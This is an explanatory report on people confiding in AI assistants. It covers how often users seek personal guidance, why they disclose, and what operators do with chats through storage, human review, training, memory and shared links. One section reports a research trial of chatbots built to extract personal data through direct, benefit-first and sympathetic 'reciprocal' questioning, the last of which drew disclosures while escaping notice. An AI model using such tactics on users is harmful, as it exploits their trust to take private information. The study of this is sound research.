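# AI assistants as confidants: what people disclose, how conversation influences them, and what the companies owe

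## What it means to confide in an AI assistant, and how common it is

An AI assistant is a system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies in ordinary language to requests on almost any subject. People use these systems to draft letters, look things up and write code, but also to ask whether to leave a job, what a rash might be, how to get out of debt and why a partner has gone quiet. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even if only a small share of them ask such personal questions, a handful of companies receive a very large number of private disclosures.

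A disclosure is personal information that a user gives the assistant, on purpose or in passing. Personal guidance is a conversation in which a user asks what they should do, and not only for facts. The two usually occur together, since advice about a job offer, for example, depends on details such as the user's salary and mortgage. But a tenant who asks the assistant to correct the grammar in a letter about overdue rent has disclosed the debt without seeking advice about it.

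### What a person relies on in a confidant

A confidant is someone a person tells private matters to, expecting discretion and goodwill. Discretion means sharing the matter only with people the teller would accept. A family doctor, for example, may write to a specialist but not to an employer. The teller also counts on some competence, which includes the sense to say "I don't know, ask a lawyer". And the teller assumes that the listener has nothing to gain from giving one answer over another. A friend who hopes to take over the teller's flat would gain from advising them to move out.

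Human confidants let people down in all these ways. Friends gossip, relatives confidently give bad advice, and some financial advisers depend on commission from the products they recommend. Professions have rules to guard against these failures, including confidentiality, licensing and the duty to declare conflicts of interest. People who confide in friends have only looser protections, such as the friend's concern for their reputation and the secrets the friend has probably shared in return.

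An assistant fits this picture awkwardly because a model writes the reply, but the company that runs it stands to gain. This company, the operator, receives the text, decides how the model should behave and has revenue to earn. The assistant's competence therefore depends largely on the model, while its discretion and any rival interest behind its replies depend on the operator.

### How an assistant produces a reply

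Behind each assistant is a large language model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that might come next. (The "words" are actually tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) The system picks a likely word, adds it to the string and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Developers train the model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they push it towards "good" responses, using examples of ideal answers, grades from another model, or questions with known solutions, and they add constraints against harmful output. The operator also sends the model a set of standing instructions, called a system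 prompt, with every query, and revises both the prompt and the weights from time to time. The operator therefore chooses what counts as a good answer to a person in trouble through the measures it trains against.

### How the operator earns money

Operators have four main sources of revenue, and each gives them a different interest in the conversation. The simplest is the subscription. Individuals can use ChatGPT on a Free plan or pay for Go, Plus or Pro, the four account types covered by OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). A subscriber pays the same whatever she decides about her marriage, so the operator has no stake in her decision, though it has a stake in her coming back next month. Under a business contract, the customer is the employer or university, not the employee who confides in the tool at work. Advertisers, who now appear on ChatGPT, pay to reach people, which gives the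 operator a reason to care what a user may want to buy. With a commission, the seller pays the operator when a conversation ends in a purchase, so the revenue depends directly on what the user chooses. One company can draw on all four, and users on a free plan may have little idea which source funds the replies they get.

### How often people ask for guidance

Anthropic, which operates Claude, has published the most detailed count of requests for personal guidance. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, then looked for those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" qualified, but requests for objective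 information or for opinions in general terms did not. The classifier found 37,657 such conversations, about 6% of the 639,000. Anthropic's opening summary reads as though the 6% applied to the whole million, of which these conversations are less than 4%.

Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations (about 10,200), work and career for 26% (about 9,800), relationships for 12% (about 4,500) and personal finance for 11%. The rest were mainly about personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. This mix looks more like what people take to a family doctor, a mentor or a well-informed friend than like a therapist's caseload. Some of the questions carried high stakes, including those about medication doses, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt.

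Anthropic also found that in 22% of cases these users mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. That figure should be treated as a minimum, since users may not mention other support they have sought. Some said they had come to an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic does not say how many, which is unfortunate because the assistant's competence matters most for these users, who have no second opinion.

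The nearest equivalent figure for ChatGPT comes from a leaked internal OpenAI document, which The New York Times reported on 29 November 2026. The document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper the document, and the company has not published the number. *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Sky TG24, 2026) gives the same two figures. Faisal does not define life advice or give a sample size or period, so the 15% deserves less weight than Anthropic's 6%, even though ChatGPT is a far larger service.

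According to Faisal, the Times story follows a Manhattan hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who uses ChatGPT and Claude to polish his dating profile and interpret messages from the women he meets. He also uploads transcripts of his dates to Claude for analysis. A couple in their forties use ChatGPT to mediate heated arguments, and a psychotherapist in Portugal gives it transcripts of client sessions to review her own work. The hedge-fund worker and the psychotherapist are sharing other people's confidences as well as their own. Assistants may also be taking over work that friends used to do. Jake Clay, a 30-year-old in New York, told the Associated Press (2026) that fewer friends now text him to decode a message from a potential partner, because they ask a chatbot. His account is weak evidence of a trend, but transcripts can't provide better evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges,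 it cannot tell from them whom its users would otherwise have asked.

### OpenAI's published shares

OpenAI's own statistics seem to point to a figure much smaller than 15%. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. They called social and emotional use "fairly small" and disputed a 2025 estimate by Zao-Sanders that therapy and companionship were the leading use of generative AI. That estimate was based on posts and articles collected by hand from sites such as Reddit and Quora, and their objection to this method is fair. Even so, users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

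The same team sorted messages by what the user wanted. They labelled 49% as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing", where the user states views or feelings without requesting information or a task. OpenAI was generous in taking the 49% as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor, because the classifier's examples of "asking" include who was president after Lincoln. The 11% does not measure confiding, because a message can count as "expressing" simply by making no request.

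Use outside work has grown faster than use for work. Chatterji and colleagues put non-work messages at 53% of the total in June 2024 and 73% a year later. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's newest data that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests, which leaves about 68% for everything else. The newer series seems to run several points higher for work throughout, since Chatterji and colleagues put work at only 47% in mid-2024, so the lower non-work figure doesn't show that private use has shrunk since 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and non-work use as continuing in line with past trends. Non-work use also includes recipes, homework and holiday pictures, so its share is only a loose upper limit on the share for personal guidance.

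Similar caution applies to the news that advice is now the most common use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests. But Chatterji and colleagues had already found practical guidance steady at about 29% a year earlier, so advice reached the top because writing fell. The category is also broad. In the 2025 data, tutoring accounted for 10.2% of all messages and general how-to advice for another 8.5%, which leaves under 10% for health, fitness, beauty, self-care and brainstorming combined.

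### Health questions in the United States

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was speed (28% of all adults), followed by working out the cause of symptoms (25%). Adults also used them to get information at little or no cost (22%), learn about treatments (22%), learn about a diagnosis from a doctor (22%), get help with lab results (20%), and decide whether to see a doctor (15%).

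The reason most relevant to confiding is discomfort. Eighteen percent of adults, or about half of the 34% who use chatbots for health, use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Of these health users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% would be not too or not at all comfortable.

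By the same calculation, cost matters to about two-thirds of the health users, but it does not explain which people use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults do, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The people in Anthropic's data who could not afford a professional are probably not typical.

### Why the percentages do not line up

| Source | What counts | What the share is a share of | Share |
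|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User asks what they should do in their own life | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | 6% |
| OpenAI's internal document, via Faisal | "Life advice" | ChatGPT conversations | about 15% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT messages on consumer plans | 1.9% |
| Rijo, from OpenAI data | Practical advice, including tutoring | ChatGPT requests | 28.1% |
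| Kikuchi and colleagues | Any of eight health reasons, ever | US adults | 34% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from definitions. According to the data dictionary for OpenAI's usage series, each message gets only one topic label. A question about a lump goes under practical guidance, along with algebra lessons, and a request to soften a text to an ex-husband can go under writing. Only messages that don't get another label can count as "relationships and personal reflection", so the 1.9% and the leaked 15% could both be accurate.

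The results also depend on whether a study classifies single messages or whole conversations. Chatterji and colleagues classified one message from each conversation they sampled, with up to ten earlier messages as context. If a user sends ten messages, nine about the wording of a CV and one asking whether to resign, a classifier given the whole conversation may well label it as guidance, while a randomly chosen message has only a one in ten chance of being the question about resigning.

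Claude attracts many programmers. An earlier Anthropic analysis, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, found that coding made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. On ChatGPT, coding accounted for 4.2% of all messages. The first figure covers only work-related use, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a lower rate of guidance on Claude partly reflects who uses it.

Pew's 34% is a share of people, so someone who asked once counts the same as someone who asks daily. The figure is compatible with a low share of conversations. Health guidance made up about 1.6% of the Claude conversations (27% of 6%). If every conversation had that chance of being about health, a person who had about 26 conversations would have a 34% chance of at least one about health. Real use is more uneven than this, and Pew also counted plain requests for information, which Anthropic left out.

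Taken at face value, 6% means 60,000 requests for guidance per million conversations, and 15% means 150,000. Most of the gap comes from relationships. Anthropic's figures imply about 7,000 relationship conversations per million, while the leaked document implies a little under 75,000, roughly ten times as many. The totals for all other topics are much closer, at about 53,000 and more than 75,000. Part of the difference may come from classification, since a quarrel with a manager is an "interpersonal problem" in one scheme and could be a career question in the other. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the difference this explains without the company's definition.

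All of these figures probably understate how much people disclose. The 2025 ChatGPT sample excluded deleted conversations, under-18s, logged-out users, and anyone who had opted out of training on their messages. Some of these users presumably have the most to hide. Counting requests for guidance also misses what people reveal while asking for something else. For example, OpenAI's instructions to the classifier that separates work from private messages use "rewrite this HR complaint" as the example of a work message, though such a complaint may contain personal disclosures.

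## Why people tell a chatbot what they keep from others

People who confide in someone risk that the listener will think less of them, repeat the story, worry, or feel obliged to act on it. A chatbot seems to remove most of these risks. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes a respondent with bipolar disorder who tells a chatbot about considering suicide. The respondent hides this from loved ones to spare them worry, and from a therapist who might insist on inpatient treatment.

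People confided in computers long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. The program only matched keywords, but Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

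In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether the absence of a human listener makes people open up. They had participants answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed no human was involved reported less fear of disclosing, made less effort to look good, and showed sadness more openly.

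### Judgement and availability

Many of the Elon respondents give similar reasons for their openness. One wrote, "AI is not people so it's easier." Their disclosures range from the pain of miscarriages to flushing wipes down the toilet and wanting to hide it from a landlord. In a survey by PasswordManager, a commercial security site, 30% gave AI's non-judgemental feel as a reason for telling sensitive things to it rather than to people they know, and 16% said they were too embarrassed to tell anyone they know.

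Yet many users think AI has moral views. Among the 1,000 people in the Elon survey, all of whom use AI for social or emotional purposes, 42% agreed that it makes moral judgements about right and wrong and 28% disagreed, according to Rainie and Husser, who directed the survey. People may therefore be escaping the consequences of judgement more than judgement itself, since a chatbot that criticises an affair won't tell the user's family or become distant afterwards.

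Availability may matter more than embarrassment, at least for health. About 4 in 10 people who turned to AI for health information wanted help outside normal business hours, according to Gallup figures in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). HealthDay reports that 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In the Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, speed also ranked ahead of discomfort. One Elon respondent takes to AI the feelings that "can't wait for my therapist". Much of what looks like secrecy may be bad timing, since a friend may be asleep or the surgery closed until Monday, and the urge to talk may pass before then.

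Rainie and Husser found that 59% of these users would rather have a conversation with friends or family, 11% would rather have one with AI, and 27% value both similarly. But the share who prefer AI is 23% among the least sociable respondents, compared with 4% among the most sociable. Some of the least sociable might tell nobody if they couldn't tell a chatbot.

### Attention, reciprocity and questions

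Psychologists call people "openers" when their attentiveness draws out intimate disclosures from others. Assistants do something similar when they restate a problem, name the feeling behind it and ask what happened next. Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University researcher, told Newsday that chatbots give off "social cues", and people can respond to such cues without believing that anybody cares. In the Elon survey, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, but only 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being.

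Between people, one disclosure tends to invite another. A chatbot has no secrets to share in return, although it can offer sympathy and stories about other people. It can still invite disclosure by asking a follow-up question, which gives the user an opening and feels rude to leave unanswered.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much a chatbot's manner affects what people disclose. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined four conversational styles with three models. One style was that of an ordinary chatbot, and the other three were designed to elicit personal data. Direct chatbots asked for it openly, benefit-first chatbots dealt with the user's request before asking, and reciprocal chatbots added sympathy, validation and relatable stories. Participants chose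 their own topics and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation.

The direct and benefit-first chatbots got the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots got less than those, but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot, which got almost none. Zhan and colleagues still call the reciprocal approach the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes escaping notice. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary one and saw less privacy risk in them than in the direct and benefit-first ones.

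Participants also lied less to the reciprocal chatbots. The researchers checked some answers against details that participants had already given to the recruitment platform, and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Participants gave 33 of these false answers to the direct and benefit-first chatbots and 4 to the reciprocal ones. The raw disclosure counts therefore overstate how much true information the direct and benefit-first chatbots drew out, though the trial does not show by how much.

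The three data-seeking styles asked for personal information about equally often, so the difference in comfort came from how they asked. Participants showed discomfort in 34% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% with benefit-first ones. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs expected a benefit-first chatbot to ask about skills, but it asked for a name and age. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal style, whose questions followed more closely from what the user had just said, though a few participants found its relatable stories inauthentic. Because the style combined stories, sympathy and better-placed questions, the trial can't isolate the effect of reciprocity, but the complaints suggest that the stories were the weakest part.

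Asking people during a conversation made them much more likely to disclose something. More than 90% did so with the data-seeking chatbots, compared with 24% when the researchers instead offered a web form before the chat and promised a more personal experience.

The largest model, with 70 billion weights, obtained significantly more personal information than the two models with 7 and 8 billion. Participants noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. It often asked several questions at once, while the 7-billion model tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges. The larger model's persistence and more natural conversation may explain much of the gap. All three models are far weaker than current assistants, so the trial is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size today.

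Participants mostly gave ordinary details, such as age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health conditions and income less often. The trial is therefore better evidence about collecting facts than about telling secrets, which people are usually slower to do.

### Five days of relationship advice

The standard account of that slower process is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. According to the theory, relationships form as people disclose more to each other, in both breadth (the range of topics, the detail on each and the time spent on it) and depth (how intimate the information is). For example, someone might tell a new colleague about their commute and, a year later, about their divorce. If the theory carries over to chatbots, disclosure and closeness should rise together over repeated conversations.

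Memory, a feature that lets a chatbot use information from past conversations, might speed this up. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the idea with 992 people who each discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the memory group, the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and habits. In the control group, it retained nothing from one day to the next.

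The table gives effects in fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small.

| Outcome | Change per session, all groups | What memory added | What the survey profile added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Depth of disclosure, as reported by participants | +0.12 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
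| Disclosures counted in the transcripts | +0.13 | A faster rise (+0.08 per session) | No clear difference |
| Willingness to follow the advice | +0.08 | A lower start (−0.35), then a similar rise | A lower start (−0.41), then a faster rise (+0.05 per session) |
| Regret about sharing or about decisions in the study | No daily measure | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Repetition accounted for most of the change. People's sense of closeness grew almost exactly as fast with a chatbot that had no memory of earlier days as with one that did. The daily rise of 0.19 adds up to 0.76 over the four steps from the first day to the fifth. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't compare this with the effect of, say, keeping a diary for five days. The topics also changed daily, from the ideal relationship to boundaries with a draining person, and some invite more disclosure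 than others. The rise is consistent with social penetration theory, but it doesn't show that closeness caused the disclosure.

The number of disclosures rose about 60% faster among participants whose assistant had memory than in the control group, but these participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The finding is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests, and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. If it holds, users are poor judges of how much they disclose to an assistant with memory.

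The results on advice are harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people at first resisted a chatbot that seemed to know them too well. That could explain why the survey group started low, but not why the memory group did, since its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. According to a footnote in the paper, both personalised chatbots also had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies. These instructions are a better explanation, because they may have made the advice less welcome regardless of what the chatbot knew.

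According to a figure caption in the paper, the survey profile may have increased regret, but the statistical test does not support this. Five days is also a short time to come to regret a disclosure, particularly when the study offers to delete the data.

After the study, participants were also more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and the largest shift was in accepting that people share intimate information with them. They were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. People can apparently become more accepting of confiding in a chatbot within a week, at least when researchers pay them to do it.

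### What a conversation gives away

Users can control what they state more easily than what a reader can infer from it. Someone who mentions night shifts, a ward and a child's school run hasn't stated their occupation or that they are a parent, but both are easy to guess. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, October 2026) tried to measure how much a single conversation reveals in this way.

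The researchers simulated both sides of the conversations with language models. They drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had one model play each person, with instructions to treat personal information as private, while a second played the supportive chatbot. They then gave only the transcript to a model that tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation, depression and history of counselling. Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, or about seven attributes. With three guesses for each attribute, it recovered 41%. It correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45% of them.

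The simulated conversations gave evidence of about as many attributes as real counselling transcripts did (9.0 on average, compared with 9.1), but the mix was different. The level of a person's depression was apparent in 86% of the simulated conversations but only 27% of the real ones, while age was apparent in 47% and 88%. The 45% is therefore probably too high for real users, and the study probably understates how easily a reader could identify them. One of the six attributes, a distress score, also has only three possible values, so a model allowed three guesses can cover them all.

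Wang and colleagues counted an attribute as disclosed when the inferring model found evidence for it. Their results therefore don't separate what people disclose from what a system can infer, though they present them as a gap between the two. The study shows that a guarded conversation can still reveal a good deal. Exposure hardly varied with the simulated person's level of distress, which suggests that the risk isn't confined to people in crisis.

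### How many people tell secrets

Survey estimates of how many people confide in chatbots vary widely. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of US adults who use AI socially or emotionally said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. These users make up 27% of US adults, so the figure amounts to about 11% of all adults, plus any others who have done the same but were not asked. The 27% is a broad group because it includes social as well as emotional use. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support.

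DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that 32% of AI users, and 56% of self-described enthusiasts, have told a chatbot something they withheld from someone else. The survey covered 1,944 US adults from an online panel, according to CyberInsider. DuckDuckGo has an interest in alarming figures, since it sells privacy products and promotes its own Duck.ai as a more private way to use chatbots. The question, as the company describes it, covered anything withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist, so a medical problem that someone has discussed with a spouse but not with a colleague could count. The company also reports that 43% of parents who use AI have confided in this way, against 25% of users with no children at home. But its list for that comparison includes the respondent's own child, and most parents keep some things from their children.

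At the low end, PasswordManager found that nearly 10% of users had told a chatbot something they had never told anyone else. At the high end, Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a company blog post, reports that 52% had told AI something they would not tell a human. Both are weak sources, but the difference in wording explains some of the gap. Many people would not tell another person even trivial things, such as what they ate last night, but very few have a secret they have told only to a chatbot.

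The Elon answers show both problems with such counts. Some of the secrets are trivial, such as "recipes of things I pretend to be good at making". Other people refused to answer, including one who wrote, "Um, if I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?" Another declined to repeat some childhood embarrassments because "people are going to read this". That person had already typed them into a service whose staff may also be able to read them.

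### Ignorance, resignation or a reasonable trade

People say they worry about the data in their chatbot conversations. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 US adults who use ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above emails and below phone calls. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. Because 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% of the sample must have both rated the conversations as sensitive and sought health or wellness advice.

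One possible explanation is that people don't know the risks. DuckDuckGo found that 53% of its respondents did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats. But few people take privacy for granted. When Tran and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, that chats with bots like ChatGPT will stay private, the average was 40. In the Elon survey, 31% trusted completely or quite a lot that their conversations are confidential, while 39% trusted this a little or not at all. Users seem to know there is a risk but not exactly what it is. Heavy users are the exception, with 47% reporting high trust, compared with 8% of light users. Either trust leads people to use AI more or use builds trust, and in both cases the people who disclose most may be the least wary.

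Another explanation is resignation, the belief that companies will get the data whatever people do. Some of the evidence fits. Exploding Topics reports that 66% would not cut their use of AI over privacy concerns, though they might be more careful. Tran and colleagues also found nearly blanket disapproval when they asked each respondent to judge 30 invented cases in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The study tested contextual integrity, the theory that information is private when it flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was given. On this theory the recipient should matter a great deal, but ratings did not detectably differ between a hospital, an insurer and a technology company. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details raised ratings by one to four points out of 100. Even with all these protections, the estimated rating for a hospital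 was only 41, on the disapproving side of neutral.

However, many people still protect themselves, which they would not bother to do if they had given up. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial gave false names to chatbots that pried. Respondents to Tran and colleagues' survey were on average unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even for a subscription worth $200 a month, but were willing to let it use their chat history for more personal replies. They seem to be deciding what to share by whether the conversation needs it, rather than giving up.

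The remaining explanation is that people accept the risk because they benefit from disclosing. Among the health users in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. In the Elon survey, 59% said that AI gives them the support they need. These are users' own ratings and don't show whether the advice was good. But disclosure can help even without advice. Joanne Frattaroli's *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006), a review of 146 randomised studies in which people wrote or talked about upsetting experiences, found a small average benefit to health and well-being. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people talk to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Emotional disclosure helped about equally in both cases. For someone who would otherwise stay silent about an infection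 or a violent partner, a private first conversation may be worth considerable risk.

In general, then, confiding in a chatbot is best described as a reasonable trade, but people make it with poor information about the risks. They can weigh the embarrassment they avoid more easily than the inferences a company could draw from a year of chats, or the uses it may later find for them. The risks can also fall on other people. One Elon respondent, asked what they tell AI but not other people, answered, "Things my friends say I need to keep secret."

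## What happens to a disclosure after it is sent

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has just learned she has multiple sclerosis, that she owes $18,000 on credit cards and that her husband seems about to leave. She asks whether to tell him about the debt before she sees a lawyer. The rules that would govern her message are hard to find. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. This required reading 28 documents, including six for OpenAI.

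### Storage, scanning and human review

The message goes to the operator's servers, where the model runs, and the operator keeps a copy. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the text along with the account holder's name and contact details, any payment information, the IP address, the device and the time. If a woman discloses her diagnosis without typing her name, the company's record still includes both.

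Software also checks what people write. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content for fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and to use personal data to prevent harm to the user or others. Anthropic's systems look for violations of its usage policy. When they flag a chat, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Classifiers make mistakes, so a chat that breaks no rule, such as a question about debt and divorce, could also be flagged and kept.

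A person may read the message too. Google sends some Gemini chats to its own staff and outside contractors, after disconnecting them from the user's account. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Even with the Keep Activity setting off, Google (2026) still uses chats to respond and to protect itself and the public, with some help from human reviewers. King and colleagues quote Google's advice not to enter confidential information that users wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which few people asking about a diagnosis could follow.

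A chat disconnected from an account still contains what the user wrote in it. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one user from the material.

### Training and deletion

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train their models on users' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window because its written policies did not mention AI training. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who opted in. In 2025 it changed this and gave existing users until 8 October to choose a setting if they wanted to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Business customers' chats are generally exempt unless the customer opts in, while individuals have to look for a way to opt out.

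The main terms for the three largest assistants are as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user changes the activity setting |
| Automatic deletion of ordinary chats | None; they stay until the user deletes them | No fixed period | After 18 months; the user can choose 3 or 36 months, or never |
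| Removal after the user deletes a chat | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Does not reach chats that people have reviewed |
| Main exceptions | Legal duties, security, banned content, de-identified training data | Flagged chats, legal duties, de-identified training data (up to 5 years) | Reviewed chats (up to 3 years) |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; deleted within 30 days | No training | Kept for 72 hours |

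The woman's choices work best if she makes them before she confides. Opting out stops OpenAI from training on new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but it doesn't cover the one she had last night. If she deletes that conversation, OpenAI may still keep a copy for training if it has already removed the identifying details. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but not out of training already in progress or models already built. Training on a message slightly adjusts billions of a model's weights, so there is no single entry to erase.

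Anthropic's opt-out also has exceptions, according to a copy of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Even if a user opts out, Anthropic trains on conversations that its systems flag for safety review and on material that she reports, for example through the feedback buttons. If she gives a kind reply a thumbs-up, Anthropic may store the whole conversation, though she probably thinks she is rating only that reply. Anthropic keeps feedback data for five years.

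Removing identifying details from chats protects users less than it seems to. Of the six developers, only Microsoft described removing specific items such as names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training. But a message can identify its writer without any of these, for instance if she mentions that she is the only music teacher in a small town.

### Inference and memory

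A system can infer what a user never states by combining weak clues. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 users is about to separate from a partner. These users are 20 times as likely as others to ask how to open a bank account in their own name, and 8 times as likely to ask what a one-bedroom flat costs. The bank question multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 20, which raises the probability of a separation from 1% to about 17%. If the two clues are independent, the question about the flat multiplies the odds by another 8 and brings the probability to about 62%. A system that guessed such users were separating would still be wrong about 38% of the time, and a false guess about someone's relationship can also do harm.

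A language model learns similar associations from huge amounts of text, though it does not carry out this sum explicitly. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) by asking models to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Assistants have an advantage over readers of public comments because users give them context they would leave out elsewhere. In an example from King and colleagues, a conversation may reveal both that someone has HIV and how they caught it.

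OpenAI infers at least one characteristic of its users, since it estimates their ages to adapt the service. OpenAI also states in its US policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. This commitment limits what the company does with data that is already sensitive, such as a stated diagnosis, but doesn't clearly prevent it from inferring a diagnosis from ordinary questions about tiredness and numb fingers.

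Memory makes inference easier by combining clues from different days. In a typical design, the system saves a detail or summary from one conversation and adds it to the text the model reads before answering in another. King and colleagues found that OpenAI and Microsoft had this kind of personalisation on by default in 2025. If the woman asks for help with a job application in March, the assistant may suggest part-time work because it has a note about her illness. She may find this considerate, but if she is sharing her screen with a colleague, the suggestion could hint at an illness she has kept private.

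The theory of contextual integrity helps explain what has gone wrong. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the theory judges a flow of information by the type of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Usually the neurologist and the careers adviser are different people, and the patient decides what each of them hears. An assistant fills both roles, so the diagnosis can carry over from medical advice to careers advice without any outsider receiving it. Some stored facts may also reach other companies. ChatGPT can use memories to shape the queries it sends to outside search companies, according to an OpenAI page that King and colleagues quote.

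Users can turn memory off or remove individual entries. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a saved memory as separate controls, so someone who wants to remove a diagnosis they disclosed should do both. Operators may also use past chats to choose adverts.

### Shared links, work accounts and preservation orders

If the woman shares the chat with her sister, the service creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. If search engines index that page, strangers can find it without the link. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was indexing shared ChatGPT conversations, some of which contained passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. Tran and colleagues describe the sharing as inadvertent. King and colleagues put more of the responsibility on OpenAI, which had made shared chats available for indexing and withdrew the feature after a public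 backlash. Their account is fairer to users, since few people who share a chat mean to publish it. King and colleagues also found that Amazon posted shared chats from its Nova assistant for indexing, with the user's name removed.

A message sent from a work account might be better protected from use in training, but the user's employer may be able to read it. Under OpenAI's policy, the administrators of a business account can access and control members' accounts, including their chats. A personal account that uses a work email address is less exposed, but OpenAI may tell the employer that it exists so that the employer can add it to the business account. Anthropic's July policy also provides for linking such accounts to the employer's.

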